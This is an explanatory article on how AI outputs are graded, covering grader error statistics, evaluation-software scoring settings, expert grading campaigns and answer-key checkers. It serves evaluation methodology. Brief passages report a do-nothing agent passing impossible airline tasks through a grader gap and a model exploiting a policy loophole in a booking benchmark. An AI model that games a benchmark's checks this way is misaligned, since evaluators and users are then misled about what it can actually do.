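# Grading AI outputs as correct or incorrect: human graders, software checkers, mixed pipelines and the limits of a binary verdict

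## What a grader does, and what it means to treat it as a black box

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and measures how well it does on them. The tasks might be exam questions, software bugs to fix or flights to book for a customer. A grader marks the model's output on each task correct or incorrect, and the score is usually the percentage marked correct.

A grader is whatever marks an AI's output. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, divides graders into programs, models and people. A program that grades by fixed rules, here called a checker, can compare an answer with a key or run tests on submitted code. A language model or a person can read the output and apply written grading instructions. Evaluators often combine several graders, for instance by passing an output only if every grader passes it, or if its weighted scores add up to more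 than a threshold. An evaluator who uses the final pass or fail verdict without looking at how the grader reached it is treating the grader as a black box.

Some notation helps. Write x for the task and y for the model's output. The grader is then a function G(x, y) that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Whether the output really is correct is a separate quantity, Z, which is also 1 or 0. After n tasks the reported score is the mean verdict:

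score = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n

The evaluator wants to know the mean of Z. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sets the problem up this way for language models that act as graders. It defines Z as the judgement that people would give, and assumes that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. That assumption is harmless for arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on it when the output is legal advice or an essay.

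Software engineers met the same difficulty decades earlier. In black-box testing, a tester feeds inputs to a program and checks the outputs without reading the code. The tester therefore needs some way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, called a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the "oracle problem". *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false", and to pass that output the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance. Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that is always right, but add that it is knowable only in trivial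 cases. Z is the same oracle. Black-box testing treats only the program as a black box, while black-box grading treats the oracle as one too.

### Why evaluators leave the box closed

The main reason is that the usual statistics can be computed from the bits alone. Accuracy is their mean. An agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so evaluators often run each task several times, and the bits are also enough to summarize these repeated runs. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of where agents' failures come from, uses four runs per task. On its pass-or-fail benchmarks, it reports the chance that a randomly chosen run succeeds and the share of tasks the agent solved at least once, both computed from a table of zeros and ones.

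A common statistic of this kind is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model made n attempts at a task and c of them passed, NVIDIA's evaluation software computes it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. With 8 attempts and 3 passes, pass@1 is 3/8, or 37.5%, and pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, or about 93%. Anthropic also describes a stricter measure, written pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts pass. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three times running only about 42% of the time.

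These formulas don't depend on how G works, so an evaluator can replace a checker with a language model and leave the rest of the code alone. *Scoring Workflow*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, Inspect, describes scoring as a step that can run separately on saved outputs, so an evaluator can try a new grader without generating the answers again. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends building evaluations from interchangeable modules. It also recommends using the same grader for every model in a comparison, since a difference in scores may otherwise come from the graders rather than the models.

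Automated grading is convenient, but according to the same guidance, evaluators who choose it drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. The guidance therefore recommends that they check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This means they cannot treat the grader entirely as a black box, since they must at least count its mistakes.

### Counting the mistakes

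Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 60 of them correct, and a grader marks them as follows.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The 12 wrong outputs that passed are false accepts, and the 6 correct outputs that failed are false rejects. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the grader passes, here 54/60 or 90%. Specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it fails, here 28/40 or 70%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.6. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that passes correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, since its verdicts then carry no information about correctness.

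The reported score is 66%, but the true accuracy is 60%. The grader misjudged 18 outputs, but the two kinds of mistake partly cancel, so the score is off by only 6 points. Whether the score is too high or too low depends on the model as well as the grader. Lee and colleagues analyze a grader with these error rates and show that it overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, because it produces few wrong outputs for the grader to accept by mistake and many correct ones for it to reject.

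J matters most for comparisons. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that a grader multiplies the true difference between two models by J. If one model is right on 60% of tasks and another on 80%, the grader in the table reports 66% and 78%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. The order stays the same, but noise may hide a small real difference. An evaluator who knows both of the grader's error rates can reverse the calculation to estimate the true scores.

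A grader's accuracy, 82% in the table, is simpler to report than J, but it depends heavily on the mix of correct and incorrect outputs. If 90 of 100 outputs are correct, a grader that passes everything is right 90% of the time and has a J of 0.

Repeated attempts can make false accepts much worse. If a model never solves a task and the grader passes 30% of wrong outputs, independently on each attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts passes is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Under pass@4, the task would look mostly solved. Real errors are rarely independent, and a checker that rejects a particular wrong answer will reject it every time, so the 76% figure is only an illustration.

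### When there is only a second grader

All of this assumes that someone knows Z. Often the evaluator has only a second grader's verdicts on the same outputs, and can measure how far the two agree. Raw agreement flatters graders that pass nearly everything. Suppose two graders each pass 90 outputs out of 100 and give the same verdict on 90. If they had passed outputs at random at those rates, they would both have passed 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both have failed 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for 82% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

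kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each grader had passed half the outputs, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to choose a grader, partly because it can fall towards zero when one kind of output is rare, even if the grader handles the rare kind well. The objection is fair, but in this example kappa is low because the graders often disagree about which outputs fail. They both pass 85 outputs, both fail 5 and split on the other 10. Each grader fails 10 outputs, and the other passes half of them. The 90% agreement figure hides this, which matters to anyone trying to catch wrong answers. Their more fundamental objection is that kappa measures consistency between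 two sources of labels, and two graders can agree on the same wrong verdicts.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

A grader makes a verdict error when it reaches a bad verdict by misapplying its criterion. For example, a tired person misreads an answer, or a language model told to accept equivalent answers marks "0.5" wrong because the key has "1/2". A grader can also apply its criterion faithfully when the criterion is not what the evaluator meant by correct. This is a specification error, which a more careful grader would not fix.

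τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests, has a well-known case. Some of its airline tasks are impossible on purpose: a customer asks to change a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the ticket alone, so it passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that this do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, managed 35%.

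Specification errors can also cause a grader to fail good work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in the successor benchmark τ2-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had planned for. The evaluation as written marked this as a failure. A more ordinary case comes from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on technical computing tasks. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can fail because it saved a correct script somewhere else.

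Running the grader again would catch none of these. A checker with fixed rules returns the same verdict every time, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that this trivial consistency is no evidence that the verdict is valid. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. The answer "a language model judged it" only describes how the verdict was produced. The model may have relied on a written specification, on criteria that a person supplied, or only on what it learned in training. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of software-testing oracles that involve language models and found that just over half of the oracles reach a verdict without any specification.

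The distinction also affects the table of 100 outputs, because someone has to fill in the column for Z. If the people labelling outputs follow the same written rule as the grader, they will also mark the empty airline response correct, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity will look excellent. The error shows up only when the labels follow the intended meaning, which people may disagree about. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single ground-truth oracle for a software system, since individual engineers and users may have different ideas of correct behaviour. Anthropic's practical test is that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on a task. If they would not, the task needs rewriting before anyone evaluates the grader.

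### Outputs that never get a verdict

The formula for the score divides by n. Some runs crash, and graders sometimes return text from which no verdict can be extracted, so an evaluator has to decide whether to count those cases in n. This choice is usually made in the evaluation software's settings, where few readers of the score will see it.

Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, for example, allows three outcomes. An output can get a score, the scoring can end in an error, or the scorer can finish without a verdict, which leaves the output "unscored". Only outputs with a score count toward the average. In the policy's example, one output is correct, one is incorrect, one has a scoring error and one gets an unreadable verdict from a model grader, so the reported accuracy is 1/2. Suppose instead that the third output's run had crashed while the model was still working, and the evaluator had turned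 on the score_on_error option. Inspect would then grade the unfinished work. If it marked that work incorrect, accuracy would be 1/3. An evaluator who counted everything except a pass as a failure would report 1/4.

Inspect handles an unreadable output differently depending on whether it came from the tested model or the model grader. If the tested model ignores the required answer format, Inspect's built-in answer-matching scorers mark the answer incorrect and it stays in the average. If the grader's reply is unreadable, the tested model's answer is dropped from the average, on the reasoning that the grader is part of the measuring instrument. That seems fair to the model, but dropping answers is harmless only if the grader fails at random. If 60 answers pass, 30 fail and 10 go unscored, the reported pass rate is 67%. If the unscored answers were mainly long, confused and wrong, the pass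 rate with proper verdicts would have been close to 60%.

Other settings also affect scores. By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first error unless the evaluator chooses to tolerate crashes. Evaluators can also rerun crashed outputs, but Inspect's *Handling Errors* warns that this can skew results, because the kinds of input that trigger crashes then get extra chances to succeed. When each task runs more than once, the default averaging can hide missing verdicts. For example, a task with one correct run and one unscored run goes into the average as fully correct and is left out of the final count of unscored tasks. On one of its coding benchmarks, *When Agents Fail* keeps a correct result even if the system running the agent later records an abnormal exit. The resources given to a run can matter too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the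 gap between the most and least generously resourced set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 6 percentage points, while the leading models on such benchmarks are often only a few points apart.

### What to ask of a grader

To interpret a score, readers need to know which way its grader errs, how often, on which models' outputs, and against which meaning of "correct". It is easy to overlook that error rates can differ between models. The result that a grader shrinks every gap by a factor of J holds only if its error rates are the same for both models. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of tasks and the grader passes 90% of correct outputs from either, but it passes 30% of one model's wrong answers and 10% of the other's, perhaps because the first model writes more persuasively. The scores come out at 66% and 58%, an 8-point gap between equally accurate models. Collot and colleagues therefore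 recommend testing a grader on human-labelled outputs from several models.

Published reports could include some of this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, calls for developers to state whether they validated an automated grader against people, against another automated grader or not at all, how well the two agreed, and whether the comparison covered every item or a subset. An agreement figure helps readers estimate how often the grader errs. They need separate figures for false accepts and false rejects to see the direction of its errors, and they have to read the graders' instructions to learn what "correct" meant.

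## Human graders

People grade AI outputs when neither an answer key nor a test can settle whether the work is right, as with a research proof, a business plan or a reply to someone in distress. They also supply most of the trusted labels that evaluators use to check other graders. How reliable those labels are depends a good deal on how the evaluator organises the grading.

### Running a grading campaign

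In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. The organisers set up a message board instead of formal grading for the first round, and according to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, they soon found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second round, in which 39 proofs from four AI systems went through something close to a journal's peer review.

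The organisers first chose graders who could catch a subtle mistake. Each problem's authors suggested experts in its field, and the organisers signed up three per problem, 30 in all. On a problem in probability theory, one system cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which invalidated the proof. The referees caught the error, but the organisers note that a non-expert would have struggled to. In a small field, though, the best-qualified referees may have a stake in the work. One referee called it "pretty shocking" that a proof did not cite the referee's own paper.

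Written instructions keep graders from drawing the line between pass and fail in different places. Referees rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject, and the top two ratings counted as a pass. When some referees asked where minor revisions end, the organisers told them to imagine that a mathematician in the field had repaired the gap. If they would not need to check the repair, the revisions were minor; if they would, the revisions were major. The organisers also ruled that bad writing or missing citations could not push a correct, comprehensible proof below minor revisions. One passing proof followed a published paper line by line in places without citing it, which would probably have led a journal to reject it at once. A pass therefore means that the mathematics is essentially right, even if a journal would not publish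 the proof.

The organisers gave each proof a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only the editors knew which system had written it. This guards against graders who favour or distrust a particular company's model. In *RMA* (2026), a study of AI agents for research mathematics, the experts also graded without system names and saw the solutions in random order so that no system always came first.

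Each grader should then reach a verdict before seeing anyone else's, because people tend to stay close to the first judgement they see, an effect called anchoring. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 lay people to judge from witness testimony whether defendants were guilty. About half of them first saw what they took to be an AI's assessment. When that assessment was wrong, 36.8% of this group judged the case accurately, compared with 66.2% of those who judged before seeing it. When it was right, seeing it first helped. Graders who see a machine's verdict first therefore tend to share its errors, so their labels are a poor check on that machine.

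Graders also have to record their early verdict. In the same experiment, the people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them were accurate after that, no longer clearly better than the other group. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of handwritten university exams, the examiner kept such a record, grading every paper before looking at the AI's marks and then logging 19 adjustments with a reason for each. The examiner overruled the AI in one case because it had given credit for keywords, and in another raised a zero to half a mark after rereading an ambiguous answer.

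Tired graders are more likely to accept a machine's verdict without checking it properly. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this the rubber-stamp effect. They suggest planting wrong labels among the machine's verdicts and rewarding graders who catch them. The share of planted errors that graders miss indicates how carefully they are checking.

Having several people grade each output protects against one grader's mistake. If three graders each pass a correct proof 80% of the time, independently, a majority of them will pass it about 90% of the time. A majority vote doesn't correct a misunderstanding that all three share. The evaluator also has to record who graded what. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), a study of which work tasks people could hand to AI agents, nobody recorded which rater scored which task, so the human ratings can't be used to estimate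 how far the raters disagreed.

Finally, someone has to combine the separate verdicts into one. First Proof's editors read the referees' reports and decided. *RMA* counted a first-round proof as correct if all its experts accepted it, incorrect if all rejected it, and inconclusive otherwise. The choice of rule can change a score considerably. In the example with three graders, a majority passes the correct proof 90% of the time, but all three pass it only 51% of the time.

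### Maintainers review code that passed its tests

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of human and automated verdicts on code changes. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, whose automated grader marks a change as correct if it passes a set of tests. METR wanted to know whether maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, would accept ("merge") the changes that pass.

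Four maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. For each change, they decided whether to accept it, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being ready. In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that fails the tests. It checked this assumption on failing changes from 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid change for only one issue.

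METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. On average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being ready, so they mostly did not think the rejected ones were bad. METR concludes that the finishing touches are partly a matter of the maintainer's taste.

A model should not lose points for missing a standard that accepted human work meets only 68% of the time, so METR divides by that baseline:

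adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68

If maintainers merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted merge rate is 50%. The test scores stay the same because the human changes all pass the tests. The average test score is 34.9 percentage points above the average merge rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterward. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues and earned a merge on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

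The adjustment is rough. It treats every rejection of a human change as a mistake by the maintainers, and it assumes that they reject good AI changes at the same rate and never accept a bad one. The baseline also rests on only 47 changes. By a rough calculation, sampling error alone means the true acceptance rate could be between about 55% and 81%, so the adjusted gap could be between about 16 and 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap is clearly real, but 24.2 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

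The maintainers sorted their rejections by whether the change failed to fix the problem, broke other code or was only of poor quality. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, which makes those changes false accepts by the tests. A rejection for poor style reflects a narrower meaning of "correct" rather than a wrong verdict by the tests, which never measured style. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also drew more complaints about functionality, while Claude Opus 4 mostly turned test failures into changes that the maintainers rejected only for quality.

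The evidence on trends is weaker. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the analysis includes only models that led the field when they came out. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. The gap between test scores and merge rates also varies by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Since pytest had a single maintainer, the data cannot show whether its large gap is due to weak tests or a strict reviewer.

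METR lists several reasons for caution. The models had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after feedback, so METR does not claim that the models are incapable of mergeable work. It thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally run on a proposed change. METR told them that the changes had passed a test-based grader, which may have made them more lenient. They did not know who had written each change, but they could have recognised an old human change or guessed from the style that an AI had written one. METR also checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw the same issue again, and found no sign of this.

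### Comparing AI work with a professional's

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) graded model outputs by comparing them with human work in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced a deliverable for each. On a set of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's deliverable with the human one, both unlabelled, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task.

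The researchers removed model names from the filenames, but this did not fully hide which model had produced each output. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. The researchers left style and content alone because editing them would have changed the work being graded.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

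agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

averaged over pairs of graders and then over outputs. Human graders reached 70.8%, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. These figures look better than they are, because two graders who each tossed a coin would reach 50%. The researchers say that kappa is less directly applicable to three ordered scores, but weighted versions of kappa exist for that purpose and would have made the figure easier to interpret. A follow-up gives a more concrete sense of the noise. When other experts looked again at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings said that the model's work was actually the better.

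A win in GDPval means a grader preferred the model's work to one professional's, which is not quite the same as judging it correct. Both deliverables may contain errors, or both may be usable. The most common rating for GPT-5's losing work was "acceptable but subpar".

### How far experts agree

Some of the lowest agreement between graders is in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models on eight factors, using shared instructions and a calibrated rubric. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Many researchers regard 0.40 as the minimum for acceptable reliability. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm,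 where a wrong verdict could do the most damage.

More raters would not have resolved the disagreement, because it was systematic. Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described three coherent approaches: putting safety first, putting keeping the person engaged first, and stressing cultural context. These approaches led to different ratings of the same response.

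Experts agree much more on concrete questions. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts who had not helped write the standards classified sources by type and reached 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Agreement can also vary by subject. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts who checked which claims an answer covered reached an alpha of 0.75 on sepsis but 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure is based on only 16 claims.

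High reliability figures can also mislead when they describe the average of several raters. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the averaged grades of five experts had reliabilities between 0.75 and 0.94. By the standard conversion, 0.75 for an average of five raters corresponds to about 0.37 for one, so an evaluator who used the same rubric with a single expert would get much noisier grades. Single raters can still be reliable, as in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where the 47 evaluators reached 0.84 on the single-rater measure.

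Raw agreement on a binary verdict can also mislead. In the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI agents on freelance projects, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a client would accept the work, but only 56.9% when they compared two AI deliverables and could call a tie. The accept-or-reject question may be easier, or evaluators may often have agreed by chance because most of the work got the same verdict.

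Disagreement between graders matters more when the effect under study is small. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated the quality of outputs 0.39 points higher with extra instructions, but their ratings differed by 0.67 points on average. With so few outputs, the study cannot show that the instructions helped.

### A person can be a black box too

In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation*, Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, disputes many evaluators' assumption that adding a person makes a grading process transparent. People who correct a machine's scores are prone to anchoring, and she concludes that they usually agree blindly. That overstates the result of the experiment she cites, by Agudo and colleagues, in which only 25 of the 150 participants went along with the wrong assessment. But the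 wrong assessment did make judgements less accurate, so her advice to have people grade first is sound.

Dietz also objects to the usual remedy, which is to have a person grade first, without help. That person often has to compress a long answer and a complicated standard into one number, which she calls black-box labelling. Two graders may interpret the standard differently or overlook different facts, and the number doesn't show either problem. Graders also revise their criteria as they go, so the same person may apply different standards on different days. An evaluator who tunes an automated grader to match these numbers copies any such oversights and inconsistencies into it.

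Dietz and colleagues recommend splitting a complex judgement into smaller steps and asking for reasons at each. METR's rejection categories do some of this, and First Proof published its referees' reports, so readers can see why a proof failed. Splitting has limits, though. The psychiatrists had eight separate factors to rate, but Jafari and colleagues found that they relied on an overall sense of risk rather than telling the factors apart. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, experts who marked individual checklist items seldom gave opposite answers, but they could also answer "partial", whereas a binary verdict would have made them choose yes or no. Dietz prefers to have experts list the facts that a good answer needs and a language model look for them.

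### Cost, and what experts can settle

Good human grading is slow and expensive. GDPval graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable for the first time, at a cost of about $86 in wages. The task itself took a professional about 404 minutes and cost about $361. At the graders' rate, nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks would cost about $170,000 per model, although repeat gradings of a familiar task are probably quicker. In First Proof's second round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten problems for $117, while grading it and the three other systems took 30 mathematicians and a two-day meeting.

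Evaluators can save money by hiring less specialised graders or giving them less time, but both make subtle errors easier to miss. The designers of the *Remote Labor Index* asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on each accept-or-reject decision. They expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and longer reviews in response. Human grading may therefore get more expensive as models improve. First Proof's third round, in October 2026, penalised AI systems for wasting referees' time. A wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank submission scored zero, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The best system still solved nine of the ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

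Spending more on grading improves the verdict only if there is a correct answer to find. A referee who spots a gap in a proof can show it to the others, and they will normally come to agree. The psychiatrists had no such fact to show each other. If one of them rates a response 1 and another rates it 5, the average is 3, which neither would defend. The "true" label Z is then whatever the rule for settling disagreements produces, and a different panel or rule could produce a different label. An evaluator can still use such labels, but should name the panel, state the rule and publish the individual verdicts.

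Even where a correct answer exists, a majority may miss it. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), clinicians judged how urgently patients needed attention and were unanimous on only 42.8% of cases. The researchers scored an AI agent against the majority, but acknowledge that the agent or the outvoted clinician may sometimes have been right. They left out 33 of the 500 cases because the clinicians split three ways. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which built a test for automated proof graders from First Proof's second round, excluded every proof on which the referees disagreed. That makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also means the test doesn't measure how well automated graders handle the proofs that divided the experts.

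## Software that compares final answers with a key

Many questions in maths, science and professional exams have a short final answer that the evaluator knows in advance. A checker can compare a model's answer with this key in a fraction of a second, at almost no cost. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, divides the job into three steps: extracting the final answer from the output, normalising it to a standard form, and testing whether it is equivalent to the key.

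### Extract, normalise, compare

Before a checker can compare a model's answer with the key, it has to find the answer in the output, which may end with a sentence such as "so the probability is 1/2." Evaluators usually ask the model to put its answer after a set phrase or in a box, and the checker searches there first. If it finds nothing, it may try other patterns. The checker in *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a study of small models' mathematical reasoning, then searches for boxed expressions, numbers and concluding phrases, and marks the output wrong if none of these yields an answer.

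Normalisation then removes text that should not affect the comparison, such as spaces, dollar signs and formatting commands. Here it deletes the full stop and leaves 1/2.

The last step is the equivalence test. A string match compares the two answers character by character. A numeric test calculates both values and accepts the answer if they differ by less than a set tolerance. A symbolic algebra test rearranges the expressions to check whether they are equivalent, which also works for answers containing variables, such as 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2. The table shows the result of each test on the example and on two harder pairs in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

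| Model's answer | Key | String match | Numeric test | Symbolic algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0.5π | 90° | Rejects | Rejects (1.57 against 90) | Accepts only if it converts degrees to radians |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Rejects | Rejects (3 against 180) | Accepts only if it converts units |

Deleting units during normalisation would not help, because "3 hours" would still fail against a key of 180 minutes, and "3 minutes" would pass against a key of 3 hours. Checkers often run several tests in turn. The *Omni-R1* (2026) checker compares answers first as numbers, then as algebraic expressions, and only then, cautiously, as text. This order is meant to avoid passing wrong answers.

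Extraction can change a score more than the other two steps. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, saved one model's outputs on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and scored the same text with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the output gave 90.4%. Taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%, because some outputs put their final value elsewhere. A looser rule that searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Verma did not check the verdicts against human labels, so the highest score is not necessarily the most accurate, since the last number in a wrong solution may match the key by luck.

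The output must also contain an answer to extract. When Verma limited the same model to 256 tokens (word fragments) per output, the limit cut off 59% of the outputs and the model scored 51.6%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2%.

### How many correct answers fail

Huang and colleagues measured how often three widely used maths checkers make mistakes. They took 1,000 problems from each of four collections and generated two responses to each problem, 8,000 in all. GPT-4o then labelled whether each response matched the key. On a sample of 1,000 responses, its labels agreed closely with those of two people (kappa 0.93).

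The researchers report precision and recall. Precision is the share of passed outputs that are correct, and it was about 99% or higher for all three checkers on every collection. Recall, another name for sensitivity, is the share of correct outputs that pass. It was lower, as these figures for the strongest model's responses show.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
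| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

Huang and colleagues measured the recall of three such checkers. The VERL checker, which relies mainly on string matching, averaged 86% and fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest collection for the checkers. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, averaged 92% and 93%. All three did much worse on a set of general science questions, with recall between 35% and 58%.

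Some of the rejected answers were correct but written in a different form from the key. In one problem, the key was π/4 and the model answered 45°. In another, the key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the model wrote out the formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

A checker's precision depends partly on how many of the answers are correct to begin with, so a checker with high precision can still pass a large share of the wrong ones. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are correct and a checker has 88% recall and 99% precision. It passes 836 correct answers and about 8 of the 50 wrong ones, or roughly one in six.

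Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. The Hugging Face checker's recall averaged 92% on answers from the two models that reason at length, well below its recall on answers from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the hardest problems, which only strong models solve and which tend to have complicated answers that checkers misjudge.

When a checker rejects a larger share of a newer model's correct answers, progress looks slower than it is. Suppose an older model solves 60% of problems and the checker passes 97% of its correct answers, while a newer model solves 80% and the checker passes 92%. If no wrong answers pass, the scores are 58% and 74%, so a gain of 20 points looks like 15. A model that solved every problem might then score only 92%, and an evaluator could easily conclude that the other 8% were still too hard.

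The models in that study were small, but a recent audit found the same problem with frontier models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed the failure to the model in only 4 of 152 cases, and to faulty questions, faulty keys or the grader in the rest. One checker marked P/(3√6) wrong because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

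On PRISM-Physics, one of the three, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13% to 95% after the researchers removed flawed questions and switched to a language model as the grader. Removing 26 of the 100 questions explains little of the rise, because the number of accepted answers also rose, from an average of 13 to 70.

### The same answer under different settings

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) started from answers known to be correct and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or using a different command to format a fraction. Any rejection is therefore a false reject, so Xin did not need a label for every response, whereas Huang and colleagues did. The audit covered 4,990 answers and four checker configurations.

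The share of rewrites accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Math-Verify, the library behind the Hugging Face checker, accepted 79.9% on its default setting and 53.8% on a setting for plain expressions. The two settings gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites.

The 95.2% score came from a fairly simple string-based checker. It did so well partly because Xin scored each configuration only on the answer forms it nominally supports. For this checker, those forms exclude sets and unreduced fractions, and it rejected every example of both. Based on Xin's figures, scores would range from about 42% to 87% if every configuration were tested on all 31,266 rewrites.

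About half of the audit's rewrites changed only spacing or punctuation, and these account for 93% of the failures on Math-Verify's default setting. That setting accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. It accepted about 97% of the other rewrites. Real outputs contain a different mix of variations, so the audit's percentages are not error rates for real benchmarks, and Xin does not estimate the effect on any model's score. The audit does show that a setting few reports mention can reverse a verdict.

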